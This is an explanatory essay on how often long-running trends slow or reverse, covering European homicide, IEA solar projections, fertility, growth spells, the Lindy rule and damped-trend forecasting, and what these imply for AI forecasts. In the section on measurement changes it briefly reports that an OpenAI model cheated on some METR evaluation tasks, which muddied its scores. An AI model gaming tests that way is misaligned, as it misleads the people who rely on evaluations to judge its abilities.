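# How often long-running historical trends reverse, and what that means for AI forecasts

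## What counts as a long trend and what counts as a reversal

Homicide rates in western Europe fell for about a century up to the 1950s, as the criminologist Manuel Eisner showed in *Modernity Strikes Back* (2008). From the early 1960s they rose for thirty years.

Anyone who had extended the line in 1955 would have got both the direction and the size of the change wrong. Forecasters of artificial intelligence mostly work by extending lines. They take something measurable, such as the computing power that goes into a new model, fit a growth rate to the past few years and project it a few years ahead. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is a fair example. METR is a research organisation that measures AI systems by their time horizon, which is the length of task a system completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes skilled people. Time horizons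 had begun to grow faster, and the post used the new pace to make a median forecast of three years to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work), even though it also predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027.

The obvious objection to extrapolating a trend is that a chart doesn't show why the trend would continue. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI to a company like Tesla in its fastest years. If that growth continued long enough, the company would make up the entire world economy. Nobody believes this will happen, because everybody can see what would stop it. With AI the causes are much less clear, so it helps to look at how other long trends have ended, if they ended.

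### Trends, slowdowns and reversals

A trend is a sustained movement of a measured quantity in one direction, at a rate that can be roughly described. For the historical cases, "long" means about a century or more. AI series are far shorter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports a growth rate for training runs that covers only the years since 2020 (*Trends in AI* dashboard, 2026).

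Applying the phrase "roughly describable" takes a good deal of judgement. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, which describes a research group's search for sudden leaps in technology, gives the example of a measure that stays flat from 1900 to 1967 and then climbs steeply. For a data point in 1992, the researchers might take the past trend to be a straight line since 1967 or an exponential curve since 1900. They settled such cases by eye, and the choice can determine whether a change counts as a leap. For example, a measure that rises from 600 to 800 in five years has made a hundred years of progress if the researchers judge its earlier pace to be two units a year. If they judge that pace to be twenty units a year, the same rise is ten years of progress, which falls below their threshold for a leap.

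A reversal happens when the quantity itself starts moving the other way and keeps doing so for at least a decade. The ten-year minimum keeps out noise. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives an example of what can go wrong without it. The economist Albert Hirschman studied inflation in Chile, which was 84 per cent in 1955, 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961. Hirschman ended his study there, arguing that the groups fighting over the national income would learn that the fight was futile. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign that they had. The drawback of the ten-year rule is that nobody can confirm a reversal until ten years after it began.

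In a slowdown, the quantity keeps moving in the same direction, but more slowly. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

A trend break is any lasting change in a trend's rate, so a speed-up counts as well as a slowdown or a reversal. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in October 2026 that the AI developer Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) reviews formal tests for a break whose date is not known in advance, and methods for estimating when it occurred.

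People often mistake a slowdown for a reversal, usually because they have plotted the growth rate instead of the level. Imagine a port that ships these tonnages:

| Year | Tonnes shipped | Change over the decade | Growth over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10,000 | | |
| 1910 | 15,000 | +5,000 | +50% |
| 1920 | 21,000 | +6,000 | +40% |
| 1930 | 27,300 | +6,300 | +30% |
| 1940 | 32,760 | +5,460 | +20% |
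| 1950 | 36,036 | +3,276 | +10% |
| 1960 | 34,234 | −1,802 | −5% |

The percentage growth rate falls from the second decade onwards, but shipments still more than triple by 1950, and the tonnage added per decade keeps increasing until 1930. Shipments start to fall only after 1950, which counts as a reversal if the fall continued through the decade.

A slowdown delays a forecast milestone, while a reversal can prevent it. A quantity that grows fivefold a year takes about 4.3 years to grow a thousandfold. At 2.5-fold a year, it takes about 7.5 years. If it starts shrinking before then, it won't get there unless growth resumes.

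### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar to the one being forecast. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. If 20 of 100 comparable trends reversed within fifty years, the base rate is 20 per cent, and the forecaster starts from that figure and then adjusts it for whatever is specific to the new case. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* follows this plan by finding out how common abrupt progress was in other technologies, using that as a baseline for AI, and then updating it with evidence about AI itself.

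Most of the difficulty is in deciding which trends are comparable. AI computing power could be grouped with other computing hardware, with all technologies, or with investment booms. The 

breadth of each entry also changes the answer. A reply to *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a LessWrong post that tried to estimate how common sudden leaps are, pointed out that some entries on its list were broad fields, like robotics, and others were narrow products, like condoms. A broad field contains many technologies, so it has many chances to produce at least one leap, even if leaps are very rare. The same is true of reversals. A democracy is nearly always failing somewhere in the world, but we can infer little from that about the odds for any one country.

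### Cases picked for their ending

A list of trends chosen because they reversed can't show how often trends reverse without a count of the long trends it was drawn from. Five reversals give a base rate of 50 per cent if they came from ten long trends, but 1 per cent if they came from five hundred.

Work on technological leaps, which differ from reversals but pose the same counting problem, shows how much this can matter. AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 trends, in which the group found ten events that each outdid a century of earlier progress. About 32 per cent of the trends it investigated had at least one large, clear leap. The group warns on its methodology page that the cases are "heavily skewed" towards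 leaps, because it was looking for them.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* instead took fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably never thought about the question. Twelve of the fifty, or 24 per cent, seemed to show a big leap. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the figure drops to four in fifty, or 8 per cent, which is a quarter of the 32 per cent. The estimate is rough because one person made the judgements, mostly from Wikipedia entries, and the one-third share is a guess. It is still a more sensible starting point than a rate from cases that people nominated for being abrupt.

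Choosing cases by their outcome also makes it harder to identify causes. Geddes tested a popular argument that repressing organised labour helps poor countries grow. Scholars had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which all grew fast and repressed labour. When Geddes scored labour repression across a much wider set of developing countries, the relationship disappeared, because slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often. Warning signs for reversals have the same weakness. If inequality rose before five famous reversals, a forecaster still has to check whether it also rose during trends that continued.

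The bias can also be unintentional. In a sample of only East Asian countries, Geddes found a strong link between repression and growth, because the region happened to be growing fast. A sample of trends that historians have written a lot about could easily be skewed towards reversals in a similar way, since dramatic changes give historians a good reason to write. The skew can also favour continuation. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay against predicting that AI progress is about to level off, includes a "Hall Of Fame" of forecasts that called a levelling-off too early. Those are good anecdotes, but they can't show how often trends reverse either.

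### Trends that have not ended yet

Any representative sample of trends will include some that are still running, and nobody knows when they will stop. Medical statisticians have the same problem, which they call right censoring, with patients who are still alive when a study closes. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) point out in *Survival Analysis Part I* that the survival times recorded for such patients are shorter than the true ones.

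Suppose a historian studies five trends. Three reversed, after 40, 80 and 120 years. Two are still going, at ages 100 and 150. The average of the three finished trends is 80 years, which is too short because it leaves out two of the longest-lived. Treating the other two as if they ended today raises the average to 98 years, which is still too short because they haven't ended.

The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, counts each trend for as long as it has been observed. At 40 years, one of the five trends reverses, so the estimated chance of surviving that long is 4/5. At 80 years, one of the remaining four reverses, and the chance falls to 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5. The 100-year-old trend then leaves the count because its future is unknown. At 120 years, one of the last two reverses, and the chance falls to 3/5 × 1/2 = 3/10. This is the first time it drops below one half, so the median lifetime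 is 120 years, 50% longer than the naive figure.

The method works only if the cases that drop out of the count are as likely to reverse as those that remain. Historical records often don't meet that condition. The Spanish homicide series in Eisner's collection stops in 1918 and resumes in 1947, after the civil war. If record-keeping collapses in the same years that a trend reverses, the surviving data will make trends look steadier than they were.

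The start of a trend can be as uncertain as its end. Eisner's *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* dates the decline in European violence from the mid-sixteenth century, which makes the trend several times older than a decline counted from the 1850s.

### When the measure or the group changes

A trend can also appear to change only because its measurement has changed. In January 2026 METR replaced its set of 170 test tasks with a set of 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time of time horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the AI systems had not changed. On the new tasks, two versions of the older model GPT-4 scored 35 and 57 per cent lower than before and the newer GPT-5 scored 55 per cent higher, which made the trend line steeper. METR concludes that the trend is "somewhat sensitive to task composition". The shift is modest, since the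 new figure lies within the old one's margin of error, but its effect grows many times larger when a forecaster extends the line for five years.

Progress can also appear to slow because a test has too few hard tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Once systems can do nearly all the tasks, their scores may flatten even as their abilities keep growing. Scoring rules also affect the results. Metavert reports that METR got three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tasks: about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, about 71 if METR excludes those runs, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. METR regarded none of these figures as robust.

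A statistic can change in meaning even when its definition stays the same. Homicide rates count deaths, and surgeons have become much better at preventing them. Eisner cites an estimate that the American homicide rate in the late 1990s might have been up to three times higher if medicine had not improved since 1960. Homicides can therefore fall while serious attacks rise, and that reversal would not show up in the homicide rate.

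A trend can also appear to reverse because the makeup of the group being measured has changed. In a hypothetical country, 90 per cent of adults in towns and 40 per cent in villages can read, and four-fifths of adults live in towns, so the national literacy rate is 80 per cent. A generation later, the rates have risen to 92 per cent in towns and 45 per cent in villages, but half of adults now live in villages, so the national rate has fallen to 68.5 per cent. Similarly, according to Globaia, METR's estimate of the speed-up for Anthropic falls from twofold to 1.4-fold when other companies' models are added.

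One way to check whether a reversal is real is to find a series measured the same way throughout. Our World in Data's *Homicide rates across Western Europe* (2026) takes its figures before 1950 from a historical compilation and later ones from elsewhere, and the rates turn upward about a decade after the switch. The switch did not create the reversal, because Sweden's rate, which Eisner takes from death records for the whole period, also rose, from 0.7 per 100,000 in the 1960s to 1.3 in the 1980s.

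### What is at stake for AI, and where forecasters disagree

Three AI quantities matter most here. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. For leading language models, it has grown fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. Capability is what the systems can do, and the time horizon is one common measure. Safety norms are shared expectations, written or not, that limit what developers or states do with a dangerous technology, such as an expectation that companies test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

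Forecasters who expect trends to continue put the burden of proof on whoever predicts a reversal. Some use the Lindy rule, which says to expect a trend to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Others think that fast change slows down, so forecasters should assume less growth per year for years further ahead. Sceptics about the data argue that many famous trends were never established, because the records are too sparse or uneven to show a steady movement that could continue or reverse.

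They disagree about how often long trends reverse, whether the reversals had warning signs that were missing where trends carried on, and whether AI trends resemble the historical ones at all. The last question arises because European homicide took seventy years to fall by two-thirds, while training compute grows fivefold in a single year.

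## The view that a long trend should be expected to continue

No exponential trend can last forever, because growth eventually runs into a limit. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten accepts this but objects when people treat it as a reason to expect the limit soon. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that grows exponentially at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. Its early part looks almost the same whether the ceiling is near or far.

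Alexander advises forecasters who understand the process behind a trend to forecast from that process. In an epidemic, for example, the number of people who can still catch the disease gives a fair idea of when cases must slow. Otherwise, forecasters should use the Lindy rule and expect the trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. According to Ord's *The Lindy Effect* (2023), the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the rule in 1982 after Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians talked about how long careers last.

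Alexander illustrates this view with two geysers. According to their signs, one last erupted 100,000 years ago and the other ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect the second to erupt within the hour and the first not to, because arriving in the last hour of a 100,000-year wait would be an enormous coincidence.

### The arithmetic of the Lindy rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned this intuition into a formula. He first used it in 1969 on a visit to the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He estimated that the wall would last between 2.66 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later. He published the argument in *Nature* in 1993 and restated it in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007).

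Suppose somebody looks at a trend at a moment that has nothing special about it. The moment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the trend's life, so there is a 50 per cent chance that it falls in the first half, a 10 per cent chance that it falls in the first tenth, and so on. Now suppose the trend is *a* years old. It will last at least *t* more years only if its whole life is at least *a* + *t* years, which means that at most *a*/(*a* + *t*) of its life has passed. The chance of being that early is the same fraction:

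Chance of lasting at least *t* more years = *a*/(*a* + *t*)

For the Berlin Wall, this gives a 75 per cent chance of lasting more than another 2.66 years and a 25 per cent chance of lasting more than another 24, so Gott's range had a 50 per cent chance of being right. A 100-year trend has a 9 per cent chance (10/110) of ending within ten years, and a 7-year trend has a 59 per cent chance (10/17).

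| Age of the trend | Ends within 2 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 22% | 59% | 88% | 93% |
| 30 years | 6% | 25% | 63% | 77% |
| 100 years | 2% | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 400 years | 0.5% | 2% | 11% | 20% |

Alexander's figure for AI is in the top row. He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, seven years before he wrote, and so gets a 2/9 (22 per cent) chance that the trend ends within two years.

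"Ends" here means any trend break. Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend "changes shape", so his 22 per cent includes the chance that AI progress speeds up. The formula doesn't give separate probabilities for speed-ups, slowdowns and reversals. A forecaster who thought a speed-up and a slowdown equally likely would put 11 per cent on a slowdown.

Eisner dates the decline in European homicide from the mid-sixteenth century, so by 1955 it was about 400 years old. By the rule, the chance of it ending within ten years was only about 2 per cent, but the rate turned upward within the decade. One such miss doesn't refute the rule, since even if the rule is right, about one in forty trends of that age should end within ten years.

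Alexander writes that a trend will continue "on average" for as long as it already has. This is true of the median, because the chance of lasting at least another *a* years is *a*/2*a*, or one half, but the mean remaining life is infinite. For a 100-year trend, the next 900 years add about 230 years to the mean. The 9,000 years after that add another 230, and so does each later period ten times as long as the one before, so the mean grows without limit.

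Ord shows that the median and mean remaining life can't both equal the age, so anyone who uses the rule has to choose between them. Mandelbrot's version uses the mean, which requires the chance of survival to be the square of Gott's fraction. That raises the chance that the AI trend breaks within two years from 22 to 40 per cent. The writer Nassim Taleb has suggested another mechanism, in which a thing's robustness drifts up and down at random and the thing ends when its robustness hits a floor. The median remaining life is then three times the age, and the chance of a break within two years is 12 per cent. So people who all believe in "Lindy" could give chances of a break that differ by a factor of more than three for the same seven-year trend.

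### Whether the derivation holds

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's derivation is a mistake. Roughly half of all dogs alive today are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't mean a twelve-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. Caves (2008) explains in *Predicting future duration from present age* that Gott's formula holds for something whose age is unknown. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on how common long lives are among things of that kind, and the random moment of observation no longer affects it.

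Caves turned this into a bet. His colleagues owned 24 dogs, six of them over ten years old. For each of those six, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its current age. Gott declined. By 2008 all six were dead, and Caves would have won every bet. Gott replies that his formula applies to all 24 dogs together, and that the oldest are "special by definition". This reply is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the formula to long trends, because a list of century-old trends is also selected by age.

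Caves accepts that the rule follows if the forecaster starts with no idea whether such things last days or millennia (mathematically, if the probability density of a total life *T* is proportional to 1/*T*²). He calls the rule "your best bet" when there are no identifiable time scales. Human institutions usually have some, such as the length of a career or how often an organisation changes hands.

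Ord offers another derivation that doesn't assume a random observer. Suppose a trend has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows what that chance is, and any value from zero to one seems equally likely at the start. After *n* years without a break, the chance of a break in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2), a formula that Pierre-Simon Laplace published in 1814. For a 7-year trend, the chance of a break is 1/9 in the next year and 20 per cent within the next two, close to Alexander's figure.

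This is a better foundation because it explains why age should matter. Each year a trend survives is evidence that its yearly risk of ending was low all along, though age itself doesn't make the trend sturdier. Ord finds that the effect holds even if the risk rises over time, provided it doesn't rise exponentially. The risk of death does rise exponentially in human old age, so the rule fails for people.

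On the day his *Nature* article came out, Gott began a test of his formula by listing the 44 plays and musicals open in New York and the 313 heads of state and government then in office. The formula gives a 95 per cent chance that each will continue for between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. By 2016, 42 of the shows had closed, all within the range, and the formula was right for about 95 per cent of the leaders. These tests are weak because the range is so wide. For a 100-year trend, it runs from about two and a half years to 3,900 years. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Caves (2000) points out that anyone could have written down an interval that wide and been right.

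The median is also a poor way to predict a date. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect*, a LessWrong post, looks at the wheeled changing huts that British bathers used from about 1735 to the early 1920s. A forecaster who predicted every year that the huts were halfway through their life would have come within 25 per cent of their true lifespan only between 1805 and 1851, a quarter of the time. The same fraction applies to anything with a finite life, because the estimate is that close only while the thing is between 37.5 and 62.5 per cent of the way through it.

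### Solar power and birth rates

Alexander argues that forecasters expect trends to level off too early, citing solar power, birth rates and AI time horizons. Researchers fitted a sigmoid to the AI time horizons, and new models soon exceeded it.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes long-range projections every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra plotted its projections of new solar capacity against what the world installed. According to Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, each edition started from the latest installation figure and held yearly additions roughly flat from there. When the next year's figure came in higher, the agency raised the starting point and again projected roughly flat additions. Business Insider reported Hoekstra's view that the agency had been too conservative every year since 2002.

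The error was large. The 2018 edition showed yearly solar additions falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In 2024 the world added 593 gigawatts, as Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland report in the same magazine. Even the agency's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 showed additions peaking at only 657 gigawatts a year, in 2040.

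The agency can defend its main scenario as a calculation of the effect of governments' stated policies rather than a prediction, but its five-year forecasts were also too low. In 2020 it expected the world to add 1,092 gigawatts of renewable capacity of all kinds between 2022 and 2026. Two years later it expected about 1,920, a rise of 76 per cent, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*.

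The agency's solar forecasts are its most famous mistake, so they do not represent its work as a whole. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer studied the outlooks it published from 1993 to 2022 and found the projections of total energy demand largely accurate.

Birth rates give a more mixed picture than Alexander's essay suggests. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current birth rates. United Nations demographers kept expecting low rates to recover. In 1994 they projected an average of 2.01 for 2025 across the countries that now belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They lowered that projection in almost every edition between then and 2024, when it was 1.46, according to the OECD's *Fertility*.

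The Economist's *The UN revises down its population forecasts* describes how UN demographers tried to fix this. Because recoveries "keep failing to happen" in some countries, they began to assume that fertility in Italy, Japan and South Korea would stay low for years. South Korea's fertility rate was then 1.1. By 2024 it was 0.73, and the UN now projects that it will recover to 1.13 by 2064.

Extending the line would not have been reliably better, however. Suppose a forecaster in 2004 had ignored the UN and assumed that each country's rate would change by the same percentage over the next twenty years as over the last twenty. The UN estimates that the OECD prints allow a check:

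| | 1984 | 2004 | 2024 by extrapolation | 2024 actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1.85 | 1.17 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Italy | 1.46 | 1.33 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| Colombia | 3.35 | 2.36 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Japan | 1.77 | 1.29 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| Poland | 2.39 | 1.23 | 0.63 | 1.31 |
| Slovakia | 2.27 | 1.25 | 0.69 | 1.56 |
| OECD average | 2.07 | 1.66 | 1.33 | 1.46 |

Fertility fell between 1984 and 2004 in 28 of the 38 OECD countries. Extrapolating each country's decline to 2024 gives a figure that is too low for 20 of them, too high for six, and almost exactly right for Italy and South Korea. The error is very large for Slovakia. In ten of the 28, fertility was higher in 2024 than in 2004.

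Extrapolation looks worse when it starts from an earlier period. The average fertility rate in the OECD fell from 3.27 to 2.07 between 1964 and 1984. If it had kept falling at the same percentage rate, it would have reached 0.83 by 2024, which is further from the actual figure than the UN's much-criticised projection of 2.01. The demographers expected too much recovery, but they were right that the fall would slow.

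### Why experts notice the obstacles first

The solar forecasters knew far more about energy than the people who made better forecasts by extending a straight line. One explanation is that expertise makes obstacles easy to see. An expert can list what is driving a trend and how each driver will run out, and the list is often correct. Chip designs reach their physical limits, and AI companies use up the training text that is easiest to get. But then a driver that wasn't on the list takes over, and the quantity people care about keeps rising.

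Experts who list a trend's drivers cannot include those that nobody has invented yet. A more general force may also lie behind the specific drivers, such as the profit available to whoever overcomes the next obstacle. If so, a forecaster should give some weight to simply extrapolating the trend, even when every known driver looks nearly exhausted.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds a stronger version of this view. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he thinks each technology follows its own S-curve, but that technologies build on one another in "a cascade of S-curves" that adds up to steady exponential growth.

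This argument is weakest on timing, because a new driver may not arrive just as the old one fades, and the trend could stay flat for years in between. AI research went through slumps, usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000. But the slumps would be hard to find on a chart of how well computers played chess, so they may not have broken any trend in capability.

A supposed general force can also turn out not to exist. Fisher and Severini describe how the American historian Henry Adams inferred a law of accelerating progress from the doubling rate of coal extraction. In 1909 he predicted that the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

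### Which trends the rule has worked for

People who extend trend lines often claim a good record, but that record depends on which trends they count. A reply published on Astral Codex Ten cites Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), American economic output and solar power. *Generalizing from One Trend*, a LessWrong post, lists failures. The 1999 book *Dow 36,000* projected a stock market boom shortly before the crash in internet shares. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but food production grew along with the population. Anyone who extended Spain's economic growth from before 2009 would also have badly overestimated its output in the following decade.

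Both lists are hand-picked, so neither can give a success rate. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post mentions better evidence from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored political and economic forecasts and found that simple trend projection did better than the pundits. This is a reason to prefer trend projection to pundits, but it doesn't show that the projections were usually right or that they would beat a careful model of causes.

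Some trends have an obvious limit. If a population of 1,000 people grew by 0.9 per cent a year, it would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe after about 20,000 years. A limit that remote doesn't help with a ten-year forecast, but a nearby one overrides the Lindy rule. A quantity that would reach its ceiling in four years at its present pace can't keep that pace for ten, however long it has been growing. Defenders of the rule can accept this, since they recommend it only to people who don't know of a limit.

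A harder objection to answer is that people don't notice trends at random times. Gott says he wouldn't use his formula at a wedding, because the guests have come to see the beginning of the marriage. Many people likewise hear about a trend because it has just taken off, so the rule underestimates how long it has left. Others hear about it only when it is most famous, and the rule may then overestimate. Nobody knows which bias applies to AI.

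The start date matters even more. Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary choice. If AI's trend began in 2017, another date he mentions, the chance of a break within two years is 18 per cent. If AI is a continuation of Moore's law, which dates from 1965, the chance is 3 per cent. Sales of AI chips have grown at their present rate only since 2024, and for a two-year-old trend the chance is 50 per cent. The formula gives no basis for choosing between these dates, so a forecaster who picks one is making a judgement about what is driving the trend.

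### Extending the line or modelling the causes

The strongest critics of extrapolation argue that forecasters can predict when a trend will end only by understanding its causes. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, grew about 300-fold in three years, from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in early 2026. The Lindy rule gives this trend an even chance of lasting another three years, which would bring revenue to $9 trillion. It gives a one-in-three chance of six more years, which would bring revenue to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the output of the world economy. The size of the world economy is reason enough to reject those odds.

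Alexander would presumably agree, since the size of the world economy is the kind of knowledge that should replace the rule. He and the critics disagree on how much anyone knows about AI capability. Forecasters understand how companies build data centres and what they cost. They are less sure how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, and nobody fully understands why models keep improving as they get larger. Alexander therefore wants sceptics either to produce a model of AI progress, with numbers, or to explain why the Lindy rule isn't their default.

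That is a fair demand for forecasts a year or two ahead, where the rule gives continuation a 78 per cent chance. But by Alexander's own dating, the rule gives the present trend only a 41 per cent chance of lasting another ten years and a 33 per cent chance of lasting until 2040. Anyone who expects it to last that long needs a model of the causes as much as the sceptics do.

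## The view that unusually fast change fades

In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (2014), the economists Pritchett and Summers reverse Alexander's burden of proof, at least for national economic growth. They think forecasters should expect fast growth to slow unless they have a good reason to believe it won't. Asked why China and India would slow down, they answer, "Mainly, because that is what rapid growth does."

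This is regression to the mean, the tendency for more ordinary values to follow unusually high or low ones. A baseball player on a hot streak is usually both good and lucky. The player will still be good next month but probably less lucky, so the best forecast lies somewhere between the streak and the player's usual average. A forecaster can predict the decline without knowing what will go wrong.

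### How long fast growth lasts

Pritchett and Summers calculated how fast income per head grew in each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s, for 66 countries at the start and 142 by the end. The correlation between countries' growth in one decade and the next was between 0.24 and 0.36, whereas it would have been close to 1 if the same countries had always grown fastest. Growth in one decade therefore accounts for at most 13 per cent of the variation in growth between countries in the next.

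Countries' growth rates in the 1970s had about zero correlation with their growth rates in the 2000s. If each country had a fixed underlying growth rate with luck added on top, distant decades would be about as strongly correlated as neighbouring ones. Distant decades are less correlated, so the underlying rates must drift too. Random errors in poor countries' records could explain part of the low correlation between neighbouring decades, but not why the correlation falls further with distance.

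A country usually kept about 30 per cent of its lead over the world's average growth rate from one decade to the next. If the average is 2 per cent, a forecaster should therefore expect a country growing at 8 per cent to keep 1.8 points of its six-point lead and grow at 3.8 per cent in the next decade. Above-average growth lasted better than below-average growth, however. When Pritchett and Summers separated the two, countries above the average kept 44 per cent of their lead, while countries below it kept 7 per cent of their deficit.

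Growth can also stop abruptly. Brazil's income per head grew by 5.2 per cent a year from 1967 to 1980 and then hardly at all for 22 years. Pritchett and Summers list 28 spells in which a country grew by more than 6 per cent a year. The median spell lasted nine years, and the median growth rate afterwards was 2.1 per cent, almost exactly the world average.

Seven of the 28 spells were still running when the data ended in 2010. Of the 21 that had finished, two ended because growth sped up even more, in South Korea in 1982 and China in 1991. Sixteen gave way to slower growth. The other three, in Gabon, Jordan and Ecuador, were followed by a period in which income per head shrank. This is strong evidence for expecting slowdowns but little reason to expect reversals.

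The figures for length and suddenness are less solid. Correcting for the unfinished spells with the Kaplan–Meier method gives a median length of nine to eleven years. The statistical procedure behind the list also excludes spells shorter than eight years and small changes in growth. After a speed-up, for example, it records a slowdown only if growth drops by at least three percentage points. A country that lost half a point every few years might not appear to have slowed at all, so the slowdowns on the list are bound to look large.

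Regression to the mean can also mislead people about causes. Pritchett and Summers list 22 large transitions to democracy that followed a decade of above-average growth. Growth slowed after all but one, by 3.5 percentage points on average, and they suggest that a change of power upsets the private arrangements that investors rely on. But growth before these transitions averaged 4.8 per cent. If the countries had kept 0.3 of their lead over average growth, their growth would have fallen by about two points without any political change. Regression to the mean could therefore account for more than half of the slowdown.

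### The forecast for China

China's income per head grew by 9.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2010. Most forecasters expected growth to slow somewhat, and the OECD projected 6.6 per cent a year from 2011 to 2030. Pritchett and Summers put China's past growth into a regression that also allowed for poor countries' tendency to catch up, and got 5.0 per cent a year for 2013–23 and 3.3 per cent for 2023–33.

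The forecast has been too low so far for the second of those decades. Quarterly growth rates in the National Bureau of Statistics' *Preliminary Accounting Results of GDP for the Second Quarter* (2026) average 5.0 per cent for both 2024 and 2025. Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026) puts growth in the first nine months of 2026 at 4.6 per cent. These rates are for the whole economy, but Pritchett and Summers assumed almost no population growth, so the rates are close enough to rates per head. If 2026 ends at 4.6 per cent, growth would have to average about 2.6 per cent from 2027 to 2033 for the forecast to come true. The OECD's figure looks too high for these years by a similar margin, though it also averages in the 2010s.

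The size of the economy gives a rough check on the first decade. If China had kept growing at its 2000–10 rate, its economy would have reached about $31 trillion in 2026, at 2013 prices. Xinhua puts output for the first nine months of 2026 at $15.9 trillion, or about $21 trillion a year, including thirteen years of inflation. Extrapolation was therefore far less accurate than any of the forecasts that included a slowdown. The dollar total reflects inflation and exchange rates as well as real growth, so we can't use it to judge how close the 5.0 per cent forecast came.

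Pritchett and Summers also warned that the slowdown might be sudden. China's official figures show no sudden slowdown from the start of 2024 to September 2026, when growth stayed between 4.3 and 5.4 per cent. Such steady figures are weak evidence, though, because the government sets itself an annual growth target. The target for 2026 is 4.5 to 5 per cent, the lowest in decades, according to AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts*.

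China's growth has slowed a great deal, as the paper predicted, but by less than it forecast. An error of this size is ordinary, since the paper's twenty-year regression had a typical error of 1.6 points.

### The damped trend

Forecasters of business data reached a similar conclusion. In the early 1980s, Everette Gardner worked on inventory control for the US Navy, where forecasts of demand for spare parts were repeatedly too high and left warehouses overstocked. Gardner and McKenzie proposed a remedy in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985).

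The usual method estimates a series' current level and its current trend, meaning the change per period, with most weight on recent data. It then adds the full trend for every period ahead, which gives a straight line. Gardner and McKenzie shrink the trend by a fixed fraction each period. They multiply it by φ (phi), a number between 0 and 1, once for the first period, twice for the second and so on:

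Forecast *h* periods ahead = level + trend × (φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*)

Suppose a firm sells 100 units a month, sales are rising by 10 a month, and φ is 0.9.

| Months ahead | Added this month | Damped forecast | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 109.0 | 110 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 117.1 | 120 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 124.4 | 130 |
| 4 | 6.6 | 131.0 | 140 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 136.9 | 150 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 142.2 | 160 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 147.0 | 170 |
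| 8 | 4.3 | 151.3 | 180 |
| 9 | 3.9 | 155.1 | 190 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 158.6 | 200 |

The two forecasts are almost the same for a month or two. By the tenth month, the damped forecast has added 59 units and the straight line 100. The damped forecast can never exceed 190, because the sum in the formula approaches φ/(1 − φ), which is 9 here. The method gives the straight line when φ is 1 and no trend when φ is 0. The forecaster normally chooses the value of φ that would have worked best on the series' past data.

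*Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2009) shows that the formula suits trends that change suddenly as well as those that fade gently. In the paper's model, φ is the chance that the trend survives each period. If φ is 0.9, the chance of surviving ten periods is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, so the damped forecast adds 35 per cent of the original trend in the tenth period. The forecast curve is smooth because it averages many possible futures, and the trend breaks abruptly in most of them.

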